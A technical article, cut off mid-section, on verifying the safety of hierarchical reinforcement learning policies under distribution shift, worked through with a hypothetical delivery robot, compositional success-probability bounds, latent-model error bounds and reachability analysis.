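# Verifying the safety of hierarchical reinforcement learning policies under distribution shift

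## What a hierarchical policy is, and what can change after training

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. A hierarchical policy divides that rule into nested parts. A high-level policy chooses which sub-policy runs next, and each sub-policy carries out one subtask, such as crossing a room or fitting a table leg. Robotics researchers use hierarchies for long tasks because a single policy has too much to explore and may need to get many steps right before it earns any reward.

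Verifying the safety of a hierarchical policy means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it will finish its task without entering a dangerous state, or that it will do so with at least a stated probability. Every such result depends on a description of the conditions in which the policy will run. Distribution shift is any difference between the states, dynamics or observations in training or verification and those in use. After a shift, a correct result may no longer apply to the policy.

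A hierarchy makes part of verification easier, since engineers can test a controller for one room more thoroughly than a controller for a whole building. It also adds a weak point at the hand-over, when one sub-policy ends and the next starts from the resulting state.

### Decision processes, options and levels

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. Most robots have no direct access to the state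 and work from observations, such as camera images. A high expected return does not show that a policy is safe, because it is an average, and a policy can score well while colliding in one run out of fifty.

The standard definition of a sub-policy comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call it an option. An option has three components:

- an initiation set $I \subseteq S$, the states from which it may start;
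- a policy $\pi$, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option stops on arriving in state $s$.

An option for opening a door, for instance, might start only where a door is present, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop once the door is open. Another of their examples is a robot that docks with its battery charger. Its policy need only cover states in which the charger is in sight, and the option stops when the robot has docked or the charger drops out of view. An option can therefore stop without succeeding, which matters a good deal for safety. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) separates stopping from success by giving each sub-policy an entry set, an exit set of states in which it counts as finished, and a time limit. The subtask success probability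 is the chance of reaching the exit set safely and in time from a given entry state.

The high-level policy selects options as an ordinary policy selects actions, choosing the next option whenever one ends. Running the hierarchical policy produces a sequence of actions, and Sutton and colleagues call the resulting policy over actions the flat policy. The flat policy is usually not Markov. For example, a robot arm halfway between table and shelf may move up if it is picking an object up and down if it is putting the object back, even though its position is the same. Verifying a hierarchical policy therefore requires tracking which sub-policy is active, and often how long it has been running, along with the physical state.

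A hierarchy can have more than two levels, because an option may itself select other options. Planning with options can be much faster than planning by single moves. Sutton and colleagues compared the two on a grid of four rooms, where each move went in the wrong direction with probability 1/3, using eight options that each led from a room to one of its doorways. Planning by single moves spread correct values outward by one cell per pass of the algorithm, while planning with the options produced a complete optimal policy in two passes when the goal was in a doorway. The eight options alone could never solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room, so the choice of sub-policies limits what the hierarchy can do. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists easier exploration and transfer to new tasks among the benefits of skills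 extracted from recorded data. Transfer matters most for safety because it means running old sub-policies under new conditions.

### A delivery robot with five sub-policies

A hypothetical delivery robot works on one floor with five rooms: a loading bay, a workshop, a storeroom, a corridor and an office. The example adapts a labyrinth task by Neary and colleagues, in which a separate sub-policy crosses each room and any contact with lava ends the run in failure. The robot picks up a parcel in the loading bay and takes it to a delivery desk in the office. The far end of the bay opens onto both the workshop and the storeroom, either of which leads to the corridor, and the corridor leads to the office. Each room has its own sub-policy. A delivery uses four of the five, and the high-level policy's only real choice is between the workshop and the storeroom.

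The state includes the robot's position, heading and speed and the positions of people and carts. The robot observes a laser scan and a camera image, and its actions are throttle and steering. Let $G$ be the set of states in which the robot stands still at the desk, and $U$ the unsafe states: contact with a person, a wall or a shelf, or a wheel over the edge of the stairwell in the corridor. The safety requirement is

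$$\Pr[\text{the robot reaches } G \text{ within ten minutes and avoids } U \text{ until then}] \ge 0.95$$

from every permitted start state in the loading bay. A requirement of this form, to reach one set without entering another, with at least a stated probability, is a reach-avoid specification. The figure 0.95 is also the one in the labyrinth task. It allows one failed delivery in twenty, and it treats a late parcel and a fall down the stairs as equal failures. An owner who minds the stairs more would add a second, much stricter bound on entering $U$.

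The sub-policies also have to fit together. Neary and colleagues call a collection of sub-policies composable if each exit set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside every entry set. For the robot, the workshop and storeroom sub-policies must both be able to start from any state in which the loading-bay sub-policy may finish. If this condition holds, a high-level model, which is a small Markov decision process whose actions are the sub-policies, can combine bounds on the subtask success probabilities into a bound for the whole delivery.

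### Five things that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. They write the joint probability of one step, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$, as a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

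The factor $p(s)$ is a separate factor only at the start of a run, where it is the distribution of start states $p(s_0)$. Each later state results from the previous step. A shift requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms, and that change can happen between training and use or during operation.

| What changes | Factor | Example in the delivery robot | Bears on safety if the policy is fixed? |
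|---|---|---|---|
| Start states | $p(s_0)$ | Staff load parcels at another dock, so the robot starts by the opposite wall | Yes: the run begins in other states |
| Observations | $p(o\mid s)$ | A knock tilts the camera by a few degrees | Yes: the same state can lead to another action |
| Implementation of the policy | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper processor | Yes: the same observation can lead to another action |
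| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | Cleaners wax the floor, and the robot brakes over a longer distance | Yes: the same action leads to another state |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The owner raises the bonus for fast deliveries | No, unless the robot goes on learning or reads the reward as an input |

Reward comes last in the product, and no other factor contains it. If the parameters are frozen, changing the bonus therefore does not change the probability of each path the robot might take, or its chance of meeting the specification. If the robot is still learning, a new reward can change both. In a grid world where training continued throughout, Wibowo and colleagues cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1 and the reward for reaching the target from 10 to 1, while raising the penalty for each move. All three learning algorithms they tested had lower average success rates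 with these changes than without them. A new reward may also mean that the owner now wants something different. In that case, $G$ or $U$ needs rewriting, because the old proof is still valid but only for the old requirement.

Surroundings can move without a distribution shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, so the scene changes at every step but the dynamics stay the same. The dynamics do change if the obstacles begin to move at random or two cells at a time. On the delivery floor, a cleaning cart on its usual round is part of the training conditions if training included it, but a faster cart is not.

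Some shifts are hard to detect from the agent's own observations. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera image is mirrored. In both cases, 70% of its first images show "left", but after the shift the agent is on the right when it sees "left". Its observations may not reveal this until it moves, so a monitor that only compared incoming images with the training images would not raise an alarm at the start.

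Robustness to one kind of shift is also poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed a published benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in which PIE-G, a method for learning from images, succeeded about 86% of the time in its training conditions. Its success rate was 60% under the hard setting for changed colours and 16% under the hard setting for changed camera views. These policies had no hierarchy, and the training figure is an estimate from a published curve, but the gap is far too wide for error in that estimate to explain. None of the robustness studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped onto their scheme tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the implementation of the policy. Calling a policy "robust to distribution shift" therefore means very little without stating which factor changed and by how much.

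### Shifts at the hand-over

The taxonomy counts only changes in the five mechanisms as shifts, and treats the states a policy visits later in a run as consequences. This works for a hierarchical policy as a whole, but it leaves out a problem that a single sub-policy can face even when the building has not changed. During training, the corridor sub-policy starts from states its designers chose, with the robot near the middle of the doorway, pointing roughly straight ahead and moving slowly. In use, it starts wherever the workshop sub-policy finished, which may be unlike any of those states.

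*SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mismatch arises in tasks for a robot hand. Small errors accumulate while one sub-policy runs, so its final state drifts away from the states in the next one's training data. The next sub-policy may then fail even though it succeeds in isolation, and the mismatch can compound along the sequence. These sub-policies learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the argument still applies because it concerns only where a sub-policy starts compared with where it trained.

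Any of the four safety-relevant changes in the table can cause this. Suppose the wax is only on the workshop floor. The workshop sub-policy still gets the robot through its door, but 25 centimetres off centre and a little fast. This meets the sub-policy's own success criterion. The robot then hits the wall in the corridor, where nothing has changed, so an engineer who looked for the cause there would not find it.

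One remedy is to train the later sub-policy on a wider range of starting states. However, *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a sub-policy that starts from more varied states tends to finish in more varied states, so each successor needs a wider range still. In manipulation the range can become enormous, because the robot may displace parts differently each time. The paper instead trains each sub-policy to finish close to where the next one can begin. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) objects that matching each skill to the next does not ensure that all the later skills succeed.

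This last point is consistent with the idea of composable sub-policies, which can be chained when each one's exit set lies inside the next one's entry set. If every sub-policy has a proven lower bound on its success probability at every state in its entry set, this containment is enough to bound the success probability of the whole chain. But learned entry sets are usually approximate, and success varies within them. Suppose the corridor sub-policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from centred arrivals and 0.80 from off-centre ones. If 5% of arrivals in testing are off-centre, its measured success rate will be about 0.98. If the waxed floor raises that share to 50%, the rate falls to about 0.90, even though the corridor sub-policy is unchanged and every arrival is still inside its entry set. The lower bound of 0.80 still holds after this shift, but there is no bound for arrivals outside the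 entry set.

The high-level policy can also cause a shift by calling familiar sub-policies in an unfamiliar order. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, study a small racing car with one sub-policy for each of five kinds of track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. When they trained the sub-policies separately, the car reached the end of a segment in states that the next sub-policy had never trained on. The car can also finish a segment properly but close to a wall and facing it, which is a bad state for starting the next turn. Whether a finishing state is good depends on which segment follows, and there are $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, possible sequences of ten segments. Nobody can test them all, so Jothimurugan and colleagues train against an adversary that picks the worst sequence.

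The delivery robot can run its sub-policies in far fewer orders, but the same thing can happen to it. If the workshop was always the quicker way during training, the corridor sub-policy may have been trained on thousands of arrivals from the workshop and hardly any from the storeroom. When a pallet blocks the workshop, the high-level policy sensibly chooses the storeroom. Both sub-policies have been used and tested extensively, but the hand-over between them has rarely happened before.

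A high-level policy can also choose the wrong sub-policy. It may pick a permitted one whose chance of success has dropped, such as one that takes the robot through a workshop now full of people. Or it may start a sub-policy outside its entry set because a mirrored or tilted image made one doorway look like another. Neary and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that some mechanism ends each sub-policy as soon as it reaches its exit set. Their definitions also imply that the high-level policy can always identify the current group of states, as long as every sub-policy completes its subtask. Both conditions are reasonable in a simulator that provides the true state. On a physical robot, the mechanism relies on sensors, so a shift in observations can make it end a sub-policy too early, too late or in the wrong room.

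### Proofs, estimates and trials

Three kinds of evidence can support the claim that the robot meets its specification, and a shift undermines each of them differently.

A proof about a model shows that the requirement follows from a mathematical description of the policy and its surroundings. It covers every case within that description, including cases nobody has seen, but it holds only if the description is correct. Sutton and colleagues, for example, show that a plan made with options is guaranteed to achieve its computed value if the models of the options are correct. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs by the stretch of time they cover. A step-wise proof concerns a single decision and needs no model of the environment. It might show that the network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is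 straight ahead and sensor noise stays within a fixed bound. A multi-step proof follows the policy and environment together over time, so it needs dynamics that are known or that the analyst can approximate conservatively. Step-wise proofs do not add up to a multi-step proof, because a policy that is sound at every step can still drift into an unsafe state over a long run. For instance, a proof that the corridor network always brakes for a person nearby does not establish whether the robot stops in time on a waxed floor.

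A statistical estimate comes from repeated rollouts, which are simulated or real runs from a start state. If 59 independent deliveries all succeed, one can claim with 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95, because a robot below that level would succeed 59 times in a row less than 5% of the time. This method requires no model of the network, but the claim holds only for the mix of start states, floors and passers-by from which the sample came. Proofs can also use estimates. The theorem of Neary and colleagues requires a lower bound on each sub-policy's success from its worst entry state. They say this number cannot be known exactly in practice, and they estimate it from rollouts. The theorem remains true either way, but a conclusion based on estimated inputs is no more certain than the estimates.

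An observed trial is a run, or a handful of runs, that somebody watched. One collision refutes the claim that collisions cannot happen, but one clean delivery shows only that the robot is able to make it. Trials on the physical machine involve the real floor, camera and processor, which proofs and simulations lack. They therefore include the simulation-to-reality gap, the distribution shift between a simulator and the physical system, whether or not anyone has described it. Marzari and colleagues note that empirical validation alone cannot rule out rare failures, and a small number of trials cannot rule out common ones either. A robot that failed one delivery in ten, twice the permitted rate, would still complete ten in a row about 35% of the time.

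## Probability guarantees from the success rates of sub-policies

Multiplying the success rates of sub-policies gives the success rate of the whole task only under certain conditions. When these hold, a robot that crosses each of five rooms safely 99 times out of 100 should cross all five safely about 95 times out of 100. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) sets out such conditions for agents that observe their full state. The 2023 extension by Neary and colleagues covers partial observations, such as camera images, and adds a full proof and experiments on reusing sub-policies.

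### The high-level model

A designer fixes the entry sets, exit sets and time limits before any training. The method then puts two states of the environment in the same group if exactly the same sub-policies can start from both, and both are inside the target set or both are outside it. For the delivery robot, the states at the far end of the loading bay form one group, because either the workshop or the storeroom sub-policy can start there. The states in which only the corridor sub-policy can start form another. States outside the target from which no sub-policy can start all go into a failure group. This group includes the middle of each room, but that doesn't cause a problem because the high-level model only uses the robot's state when a sub-policy ends.

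Each group becomes one state of the high-level model. Because the sub-policies are composable, all the states in which a sub-policy $c$ may finish belong to the same group, $\mathrm{succ}(c)$. From any group $\tilde s$ in which $c$ can start, the model therefore needs only two outcomes:

$$\tilde P(\tilde s, c, \mathrm{succ}(c)) = p_c, \qquad \tilde P(\tilde s, c, \tilde s_\times) = 1 - p_c,$$

where $\tilde s_\times$ is the failure state. The delivery floor, with its continuous positions and speeds, shrinks to six states: the start, the end of the bay, the corridor entrance, the office entrance, the desk and failure.

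The true chance of success varies with the exact state in which a sub-policy starts, but $p_c$ is a single number. The model is still useful if $p_c$ is a lower bound. Write $\sigma_c(s)$ for the subtask success probability of $c$ from entry state $s$. The theorem is that if $\sigma_c(s) \ge p_c$ for every sub-policy $c$ and every state $s$ in its entry set, then under any high-level policy $\mu$

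$$\Pr_{\text{environment}}[\text{reach the target} \mid \mu] \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{model}}[\text{reach the goal} \mid \mu].$$

On a fixed route, the right-hand side is the product of the $p_c$ of the sub-policies along the route. Five sub-policies at 0.99 each give $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. The four that the delivery robot uses would give 0.961.

The proof takes the sub-policies in order. The loading-bay sub-policy reaches its exit set with probability at least $p_1$. It may finish in any state in that set, so let $\alpha(s)$ be the probability that it finishes in state $s$, given that it succeeded. The workshop sub-policy then succeeds with probability $\sum_s \alpha(s)\,\sigma_2(s)$. This is a weighted average of values that are each at least $p_2$, so it is also at least $p_2$, and the robot gets through both rooms with probability at least $p_1 p_2$. Repeating this step shows that the robot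 completes the whole route with probability at least the product of the sub-policies' bounds. If the high-level policy chooses at random among several routes, the same argument applies to each, and the probabilities add because each run follows only one route.

The result does not depend on the distribution $\alpha$, so arrivals can shift in any way, provided they stay inside the entry set and the sub-policy's bound holds throughout it. The proof also does not assume that successes in different rooms are independent. A robot that leaves the bay at an awkward angle may be more likely to hit something in the workshop, but $p_2$ already accounts for the worst permitted arrival. The drawback is that one bad entry state, however rare, sets the bound for the whole sub-policy.

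### Dividing a requirement among the sub-policies

Engineers usually have a requirement for the whole task before they have any sub-policies, so they need the calculation in reverse. If the delivery must succeed with probability $1-\delta = 0.95$, how reliable must each room be? Neary and colleagues answer this with an optimisation problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x,\,p}\quad & \sum_{c} p_c \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{c} x(\tilde s, c) = \mathbf{1}[\tilde s = \tilde s_I] + \sum_{(\tilde s', c') \to \tilde s} x(\tilde s', c')\, p_{c'} \quad \text{for each } \tilde s \ne \tilde s_g, \tilde s_\times,\\
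& \sum_{(\tilde s', c') \to \tilde s_g} x(\tilde s', c')\, p_{c'} \ge 1 - \delta,\\
& x \ge 0, \quad 0 \le p_c \le 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\tilde s_I$ is the starting group, $\tilde s_g$ is the goal, and $x(\tilde s, c)$ is the expected number of times the robot runs sub-policy $c$ from group $\tilde s$. The first constraint requires the robot to leave each group as often as it starts or arrives there. The second sets the probability of reaching the goal. The solution also yields a high-level policy, which picks each available sub-policy in a group in proportion to its $x$. The problem is bilinear because it multiplies the unknowns $x$ and $p$, but the high-level model is small enough for a commercial solver to find the global optimum.

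On a single route of $n$ sub-policies, the sum of the required success rates is smallest when every sub-policy has the same requirement, $(1-\delta)^{1/n}$. This is 0.987 for a delivery through four rooms, 0.990 for five rooms and 0.997 for twenty. Minimising the sum also favours routes with few sub-policies, since four at 0.987 add up to about 3.95 and five at 0.990 to about 4.95. Before training, the optimisation has no information about which rooms are hard, so the first plan takes the shorter route even if it passes something dangerous.

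The algorithm gets that information from training. It trains the sub-policy furthest below its requirement, estimates its success rate from rollouts, and solves the problem again with the estimates as extra constraints. A sub-policy's requirement may not fall below the success rate it has already achieved. Once the sub-policy has used up its training budget, its requirement may not rise above its latest estimate either. The loop ends when the predicted success of the whole task meets the specification, or when no choice of requirements can meet it. If none can, the designer has to accept a lower success probability, allow more training or divide the task differently. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), a later paper on a closely related problem, cites both versions of the framework.

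### One failure state for timeouts and accidents

Like the delivery specification, the high-level model doesn't distinguish between a late parcel and a fall down the stairs, since both lead to $\tilde s_\times$. The theorem covers only reaching the target in time. Whether it also covers avoiding hazards depends on how the designer models the environment. In the labyrinth, for example, lava ends a run. Without such a rule, a delivery robot that knocked into someone and then reached the desk in time would count as successful.

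With the rule in place, a bound of 0.951 on safe and timely completion implies that the probability of an accident before delivery is at most 0.049. That may be much too weak to be useful, because the model does not separate late parcels from falls, and the failures could be all one or all the other. An owner who tolerates one fall in 10,000 deliveries would need a completion bound of 0.9999, which the robot could meet only if it were also late no more than once in 10,000 deliveries.

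Similar reasoning gives a separate bound on accidents, although Neary and colleagues do not state one. Suppose that sub-policy $c$ enters the unsafe set with probability at most $u_c$ from every entry state. The probability of an accident along a route is then at most the sum of the $u_c$ for its sub-policies, so four sub-policies at one in 100,000 give at most one in 25,000. This bound covers the run only up to a timeout, when the high-level policy stops, and the model does not describe what happens next. Stopping is harmless for a ball in a labyrinth, but a robot moving at speed beside a stairwell needs a fallback behaviour with its own bound.

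In *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024) treat avoiding a region and reaching it as separate requirements from the start. In their example, a waste truck must stay out of residential zones while it carries hazardous waste, although the same zones are its destination at other times. They use levels of penalty, each $\eta$ times worse than the one below, where $\eta$ is larger than the number of steps in the longest detour the truck could need. In the version that prioritizes safety, an optimal policy takes any available detour to avoid crossing a forbidden zone. The analysis assumes deterministic movement and optimal policies, so it provides no probability guarantee if the truck sometimes skids or the trained policy is slightly suboptimal.

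### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the framework on the labyrinth described earlier, with a required success probability of 0.95. In the simplest version, the agent moves on a grid and always observes its position and orientation, which together give 1,600 states. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of having the effect of a different action. They trained each sub-policy in bursts of 50,000 steps, up to a total of 500,000, and ran 300 rollouts after each burst to estimate its success rate.

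The optimisation first chose the shortest route, straight down through the rooms with lava, and the algorithm trained only the four sub-policies that this route needed. The sub-policy for the upper lava room had to succeed with probability 0.97, but it reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so no improvement in the other rooms could have brought that route up to 0.95. After 800,000 training steps, the algorithm switched to a longer route around the lava, which used five other sub-policies, each required to succeed with probability 0.99. Once they met this requirement, the predicted success rate rose above 0.95. The run took about 25 minutes on a laptop, and the model's predictions stayed close to the measured success rate of the complete system throughout.

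In another version, the agent saw only a small colour image of its surroundings. The lava-room sub-policy reached a success rate of 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. This was four points short, so the algorithm again switched to the longer route. Neary and colleagues attributed the earlier ceiling of 0.88 to the slipping. The image-based result suggests that training was also partly responsible, because the best policy with full information must do at least as well as any policy that has only images of the same labyrinth. The success rate a sub-policy has reached when its training budget runs out is therefore a poor guide to what it could achieve. This may make the system less efficient by leading it to give up on a usable route, but it does not make the system less safe, because it does not lead it to overrate a route.

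The continuous version replaced the grid with a physics simulator in which the agent pushes a ball with forces of up to one newton. Each entry or exit set consisted of positions within half a metre of a chosen point, at speeds of at most half a metre per second. The composite policy met its requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy trained for the whole labyrinth had not done so after 13 million. On the grid, the single policy needed roughly 30 million steps and the composite fewer than 2 million. Neary and colleagues say this is not a fair comparison, since only the composite started with the entry and exit sets.

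The last experiment is the most relevant to changed environments. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths by arranging the same six rooms in different ways. They gave each sub-policy its position relative to its entry point instead of its position in the labyrinth, so a room produced the same observations wherever it was placed. The first labyrinth took three sub-policies and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the algorithm reused two of these and trained one more to meet a requirement computed from their recorded success rates. The combined policy's measured success rate agreed with the prediction. By the fourth labyrinth, every room on the chosen route already had a trained sub-policy, and the model predicted that the requirement would be met before the agent had taken any steps there. But only the arrangement of the rooms had changed. If one of the rooms had become more slippery,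 the recorded success rates would no longer have applied to it.

### A composite as a sub-policy

A policy that solves the labyrinth could become one sub-policy in a larger task. Neary and colleagues leave hierarchies with more levels to future work, so the following steps are derived from their theorem and are not a result they state.

Let a composite $C$ have one group of the lower high-level model as its entry set and the lower target set as its exit set. The theorem applies from every state in that group, and the model predicts the same success probability $q$ for all of them, so $\sigma_C(s) \ge q$ for every $s$ in the entry set of $C$. This is the theorem's premise one level up, with $p_C = q$. The time limit for $C$ must be at least the sum of the limits along the longest route its high-level policy can take, so that policy must not be able to loop indefinitely. The entry and exit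 sets of $C$ must also be composable with those of its new neighbours, and the upper level must let $C$ run until it finishes or times out.

A delivery across two floors uses four sub-policies on each floor and one for the lift ride between them. If each has a success rate of 0.99, the bound is 0.961 for each floor and $0.961 \times 0.99 \times 0.961 \approx 0.914$ for the whole delivery. Nine such sub-policies in a single sequence give the same bound, so nesting does not improve it, but nesting saves work when a sub-policy changes. An engineer who replaces the workshop sub-policy only needs to check that the ground floor as a whole still achieves 0.961.

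### Average success and the worst entry state

In the labyrinth, Neary and colleagues drew entry states uniformly at random and counted successes. This estimates the average success rate, but the theorem requires the worst-case rate. For the corridor sub-policy in the earlier example, the average in testing was about 0.98 and the worst case was 0.80, for off-centre arrivals. If the other three sub-policies each have a true worst case of 0.99, using the average for the corridor gives $0.99^3 \times 0.98 \approx 0.951$, which appears to meet the requirement. The valid bound is $0.99^3 \times 0.80 \approx 0.776$. A confidence bound computed from more rollouts would reduce the sampling error in the average, but not the difference between the average and the worst case.

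Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the lower bound are rough, especially in the continuous labyrinth, where each entry set is infinite. They argue that the estimates were accurate enough for high-level decisions, and the close match with measured success supports this, though certifying a route is more demanding than choosing a good one. On the grid, they could have tested each entry state separately, or even calculated the success probability exactly, because the simulator's transition probabilities are known and there are only 1,600 states. A designer can also split an entry set. If the corridor had one sub-policy for centred arrivals and another for off-centre ones, the 0.80 would apply only to off-centre arrivals, but the designer would also have to split the workshop's exit set.

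The stopping rule also biases the estimated success rates upward. Training ends as soon as the estimates pass the threshold, so a lucky batch of rollouts can end it too early. A sub-policy whose true success rate is 0.985 will score 0.99 or better in about a third of batches of 300. For five such sub-policies, the product of the true success rates is 0.927. Estimating the rates from fresh rollouts after training would remove this bias.

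People moving around the delivery floor create a deeper difficulty because they are part of the state. An entry set defined only by the robot's position and speed therefore includes states in which someone is standing right behind the door, and the worst-case success rate over that set may be close to zero. The designer could restrict the corridor's entry set to states with a clear doorway, but then the workshop sub-policy would have to finish with the doorway clear, and it can't control passers-by. This problem doesn't arise in the labyrinth, where only the agent moves.

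The image-based experiment used sub-policies that chose their actions from images, but it did not test the assumption that each sub-policy is stopped as soon as it reaches its exit set. If the detector that triggers the stop in each room fails with probability at most 0.01 from every entry state, each sub-policy's bound drops from 0.99 to 0.98, and the bound for five rooms drops from 0.951 to 0.904.

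A change in the dynamics usually invalidates $p_c$ first. If the cleaners wax only the workshop, the bound for the workshop sub-policy no longer holds. The other bounds still hold, because they apply to every arrival inside the relevant entry set. An engineer who knows which floor has changed can then restore the guarantee with one new measurement. If the wax covers five rooms and raises the failure rate in each from 1% to 3%, the bound falls to 0.859. This drop doesn't show up in the high-level model, because its probabilities stay the same until someone measures them again.

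### Learned models and a distribution over arrivals

Verification can use the distribution of arrival states instead of the worst case, which handles people behind doors more naturally. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni et al., 2025) takes this approach. Its running example is also a delivery robot, in a warehouse with forklifts and workers. The designer supplies a map of which rooms connect and a simulator of the dynamics inside them, which may otherwise be unknown. Each room has one sub-policy per exit, which must take the robot out through that exit without entering a bad state. For each door, an entrance function gives the distribution of starting states, including where the forklifts are likely to be.

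Along with each sub-policy, the method learns a latent model, a small Markov decision process whose states are clusters of real states. A neural network assigns each real state $s$ to a cluster $\phi(s)$, and the sub-policy chooses its action based only on the cluster. A planning algorithm then chooses which exit to take from each room, taking into account the door the robot entered by, because the best exit can depend on it. The planning problem grows with the size of the map, not with the number of states inside the rooms.

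The guarantee depends on how well the latent model imitates the room. The 2024 preprint by Delgrange and colleagues measures this by a transition loss $L_P$. For each real state and action, one compares the distribution of the next cluster in the simulator with the one in the latent model. The loss is the average total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The error in the predicted value then satisfies

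$$|V - \bar V| \;\le\; \frac{L_P}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

$V$ and $\bar V$ are the values in the room and in the latent model. Each value is a discounted success probability, in which a success after $i$ steps counts as $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma < 1$. The term $\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the fraction of steps spent in the reset state, and its inverse is the average length of a training episode. A discounted value cannot exceed the ordinary success probability, so a lower bound on the value is also a lower bound on that probability, although a weak one for long tasks. The designer estimates $L_P$ by simulation. About 15,000 steps are enough for an upper limit 0.01 above the estimate with 95% confidence.

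Delgrange and colleagues train in each room separately, from starting distributions that the designer chooses, so they too face a distribution shift when one sub-policy hands over to the next. They show that without further assumptions, the loss measured in training may be completely unrelated to the loss in the assembled system. To recover a bound, they assume that training covers every state the sub-policy will visit in operation. They also add an entrance loss, which measures how well the latent model predicts the states in which the agent enters a room. The bound multiplies the training loss by a factor $\kappa$ and other terms. If training and operation have the same set of possible entry states, $\kappa$ can be the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states.

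That exponent makes the bound extremely sensitive to differences between training and operation. If one entry state is twice as likely in operation as it was in training, and there are only 100 states, $\kappa$ is $2^{100}$, or more than $10^{30}$. The theorem shows what has to match, but the bound is hardly useful after a noticeable shift. The framework of Neary and colleagues avoids the ratio by requiring success from every entry state, but it then depends on a worst case that nobody can measure directly.

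The transition losses in the preprint's case study are also too large for the bound to be informative. The agent crosses a grid of rooms, each with 20 by 20 cells, and loses a life if it runs out of time or meets one of the adversaries that patrol or chase it. Delgrange and colleagues needed to train only four sub-policies, one for each direction, because the rooms were alike. Their estimated losses ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even the lowest loss gives an error bound of at least 48 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The estimates overstate the true loss, because randomness in the room raises them even when the latent model is perfect. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin toss would have an estimated loss of 0.5 but a true loss of 0. Even so, a bound of 0.05 with episodes of 50 steps would require a loss of about 0.00001, and confirming that loss to within 0.00001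 would take some 15 billion simulated steps.

The preprint's results for the assembled controller are averages over 30 rollouts, repeated with different random seeds:

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Measured success | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
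| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The sub-policies came from a nine-room grid with 11 adversaries, so the larger grids test whether they can be reused. They still reached the goal about half the time on 25 rooms, when given more lives, but almost never on 49 rooms. A single policy trained on the nine-room grid with a standard algorithm learned to reduce its contact with adversaries but struggled to find the goal, despite having three lives and a longer time limit. In every row, the latent model predicted a higher discounted value than the controller achieved, sometimes by a factor of more than 40, which would make a safety claim based on the prediction too optimistic. The published version adds a second case study, based on images from the video game *Doom*, and describes its predicted values as close to the observed ones, so the preprint's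 figures may not be representative of the final method.

Both frameworks obtain their probabilities by running the sub-policies in a simulator. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, instead learn a certificate alongside each sub-policy and combine the resulting bounds into one bound for the whole task. Delgrange and colleagues note that this method requires the designer to know the transition dynamics in advance.

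## Reachability proofs for neural sub-policies and for the switches between them

Rollouts cannot measure how a sub-policy performs from its worst entry state when the entry set is infinite. Reachability analysis covers all entry states at once, provided that someone can write down the dynamics. A program starts with the whole entry set, computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later, and repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, no entry state leads to an accident under those dynamics. If the last set also lies inside the exit set, the sub-policy always completes its subtask.

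Write $f$ for the dynamics, $\pi$ for the sub-policy and $R_0$ for the entry set. Each enclosure must satisfy

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) : s \in R_k \,\}.$$

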